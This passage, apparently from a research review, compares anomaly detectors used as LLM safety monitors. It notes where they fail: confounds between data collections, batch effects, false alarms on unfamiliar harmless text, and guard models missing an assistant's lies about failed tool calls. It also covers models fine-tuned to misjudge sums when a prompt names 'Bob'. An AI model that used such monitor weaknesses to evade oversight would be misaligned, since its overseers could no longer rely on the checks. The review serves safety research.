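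Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures probably give the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, they report 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. If so, the 2.0% figure means that the detector missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts and wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts. The AUROC is the same under either definition.

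### What the scores may be measuring

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different collections. The safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, while the OffensEval texts were social media posts. A detector that only recognised social media posts would do very well, because the test contained no harmless posts for it to flag wrongly.

The same problem affects the claims about new domains and languages. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on harmful prompts about human resources, but the safe prompts in that test came from the general collection, so it might flag harmless questions about parental leave just as readily. Its AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages came from comparing harmful prompts in that language with one general set of safe prompts.

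Differences between collections can be large. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an early-layer probe separated two *harmless* collections with an AUROC of 0.87, but separated harmful from harmless prompts within one benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.64. A middle-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.93. However, at a threshold meant to block 1% of a general collection, it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

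Recall and coverage add another confound because they compare test prompts with one another, so a prompt's score depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose k is 5 and an offensive post lies 0.6 from the nearest safe prompt. Both measures use a ball around the post that extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch. In a batch with thousands of similar posts, that neighbour may be only 0.3 away. The ball then contains no safe prompts, so both measures are zero and the post looks abnormal. If the same post arrives among 20 ordinary requests, its fifth-nearest neighbour may be 0.9 away, and the ball contains safe prompts.

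Batch size also affects recall. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected recall for safe prompts is k/n, where n is the number of test prompts. With k = 5, that is 0.02 in a batch of 250 and 0.11 in a batch of 46. If the researchers scored the harmful prompts as a separate batch, the batch's size alone could help to identify them.

In an appendix ablation across four benchmarks, FPR@95 was 21–35% with precision and density alone, 0.1–4% with the batch measures (recall and coverage) alone, and 0.1–1.6% with all four. Precision and density alone still gave an AUROC of 0.95–0.97, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the batch. But a monitor that has to judge one message at a time can't count on the lowest error rates.

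The choice of encoder also made a large difference. With larger encoders, the method's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 28–41%, although it still did much better than the other one-class detectors.

A few of the tests used safe and harmful texts that were more alike:

- On pairs of preferred and rejected answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences, no method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame toxic material in the preferred answers. A rejected answer also need not be harmful, so this is weak evidence against the method. The appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of the sources of safe training prompts elsewhere in the paper, which sits awkwardly with the claim that the training data contained nothing harmful.
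- On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the AUROC was 0.91–0.93. For this test the researchers fitted the detector to 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts. A one-class detector can therefore cope with borderline requests if it has seen enough harmless ones of the same kind.
- On 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions, the AUROC was 0.98. The safe prompts came from a general set of instructions, so the detector may have recognised the style of the disguise.

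### Safe-only detectors against trained probes

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. The researchers recorded six language models' activations at the last token of the models' own responses, then compared detectors fitted only to safe examples with a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe ones. The safe examples included the harmless parts of two of the safety benchmarks and the models' refusals on the third, so the benchmarks' style appeared in both safe and unsafe examples. However, the safe examples also included many maths and coding exercises, which are easy to tell from hate speech.

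The simplest detector uses a sparse autoencoder trained on safe activations. It groups the safe examples into 50–200 clusters, keeps the features that are most often active on safe text, and measures a new example's distance from the nearest cluster centre in those features. The table compares the probe with the best safe-only method for each model. The last column gives the share of examples from two unfamiliar but harmless datasets that the simplest detector flagged, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe text.

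| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best safe-only | Unsafe caught at 5% false alarms, probe | Unsafe caught at 5% false alarms, best safe-only | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 88% | 36% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 91% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 96% | 64% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
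| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94% | 64% | 62% |

The probe did better than the safe-only detector on every model, and the gap was much wider at a fixed false alarm rate than in AUROC. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of harm that were in the test. The reason to use safe-only detection is to catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled, and this comparison doesn't include any.

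Plain Mahalanobis distance did well here, with an average AUROC of 0.893 over the five larger models, compared with 0.904 for the paper's simplest detector and 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture. It was fitted on about 165,000 safe examples, or roughly 40 per dimension for the 8-billion-parameter models, which is enough to estimate a reasonable covariance. Activations from the model's own response may also reveal more about harm than an encoding of the prompt, since they can reflect whether the model has refused.

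The last column is the strongest evidence against equating unusual with harmful. The unfamiliar data were everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. If 10% of a system's traffic shifts to a new kind of harmless text and the detector flags 73% of it, then 100,000 requests would produce 7,300 false alarms from the new text, in addition to 4,500 from familiar text.

Chen and colleagues found that a small labelled sample largely fixes this. They fitted a separate scale and offset for each cluster by logistic regression on 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540) and half of the held-out safe ones. On a test that included the unfamiliar text, the AUROC of their simplest detector rose from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99, about the same as the supervised probe's. The correction works because unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text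 tend to fall in different clusters. With only about ten labelled examples each of unsafe and unfamiliar harmless text, the AUROC was still 0.73–0.89.

After this step the detector is contrastive, because it has learned from labelled harmful examples which clusters are unreliable. The test data came from the same new domains as the labelled sample, so false alarms could return in another new domain. Chen and colleagues do not recommend using safe-only detectors on their own.

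A stricter comparison would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested trained probes on questions about bombs and bread. Safe-only detectors might avoid the probes' false alarms if their training data contained enough harmless questions of that form, but they could then accept the bomb questions too. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks don't contain such pairs, so their results don't show whether either would happen.

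Unfamiliarity can also supplement a trained classifier as a second signal. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are language models that label conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including extreme flattery and lies about the use of software tools. In one example, every software call in the training data succeeds and is labelled "safe". When a call fails in the test and the assistant pretends it worked, the guard model misses the lie, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the error.

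The guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, raised this to 45%. That was a bigger gain than using a guard model 20 times larger. Feng and colleagues set the false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations, so the 45% doesn't account for false alarms on unfamiliar harmless conversations. They suggest adding such false alarms to the training data, so that similar text no longer counts as unusual.

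### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem posed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. If a model normally calls a sum correct because it has added up the numbers, the detector should raise an alarm when the model does so for some other reason, such as to please the user. In principle this avoids the objection about odd requests, because a model may handle an odd request in the normal way. But the detectors read activations, which depend on the input as well as on how the model processes it, so an odd request may still raise an alarm.

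*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) builds a test by fine-tuning models to judge sums in two ways. The model judges correctly when the prompt names Alice, but when the prompt names Bob, it acts as if the first digit of the correct total should be one higher, so it accepts 3 + 29 = 42.

Their detector is trained only on Alice's easy sums, in which at least one number has no more than two digits. They trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's judgement, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per sum, and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian. They tested whether this score separates Bob's hard sums from Alice's, where a hard sum is one in which both numbers have at least four digits. Averaged over eight models, the AUROC was 0.98–0.996, depending on the type of probe.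 The probes needed labels for the sums, but no part of the detector used examples of Bob's behaviour.

EleutherAI reports an average of 0.95 over a wider set of tasks, but points out that the test was easy because "Bob" never appears in the trusted data. A detector can therefore succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name, without detecting any change in the model's reasoning.

The group therefore made a harder version with many Alice-like and Bob-like names. None of the test names appeared in the trusted data, so a detector could no longer succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. The original method did significantly worse. Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves was the best replacement that could judge one example at a time, with an average AUROC of 0.87 over ten tasks.

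That average combines near-perfect AUROCs of at least 0.988 on seven tasks with much lower ones on the other three (science questions, sentiment and logical inference), which must have averaged about 0.6. For the science questions, over 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy training examples and "false" in the hard test examples, so normal behaviour on hard questions could also look abnormal. Similarly, plots of activations for questions about city populations showed a clear shift between the trusted examples and normal but harder ones.

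The best method with access to the whole test batch reached 0.94. It has no anomaly labels, but it can search for directions in which the batch varies much more than the trusted data. This helps when many anomalies share a cause, as Bob's errors do, but would help less if every anomaly were of a different kind. Recall and coverage benefit in a similar way from a batch of similar harmful prompts.

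Even where detectors score well, they may be responding to which group a name belongs to rather than to faulty reasoning. Mahalanobis distance worked about equally well whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.87) or different ones (0.86). A detector of unusual reasoning should show this pattern, since Bob can be right for the wrong reason. But a detector could also produce it by responding only to the name's group, which the model has to represent in order to treat the two groups differently.

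EleutherAI also tried using Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The detection AUROC was about 0.8 with a standard classifier, but no better than chance with one trained to resist such images.
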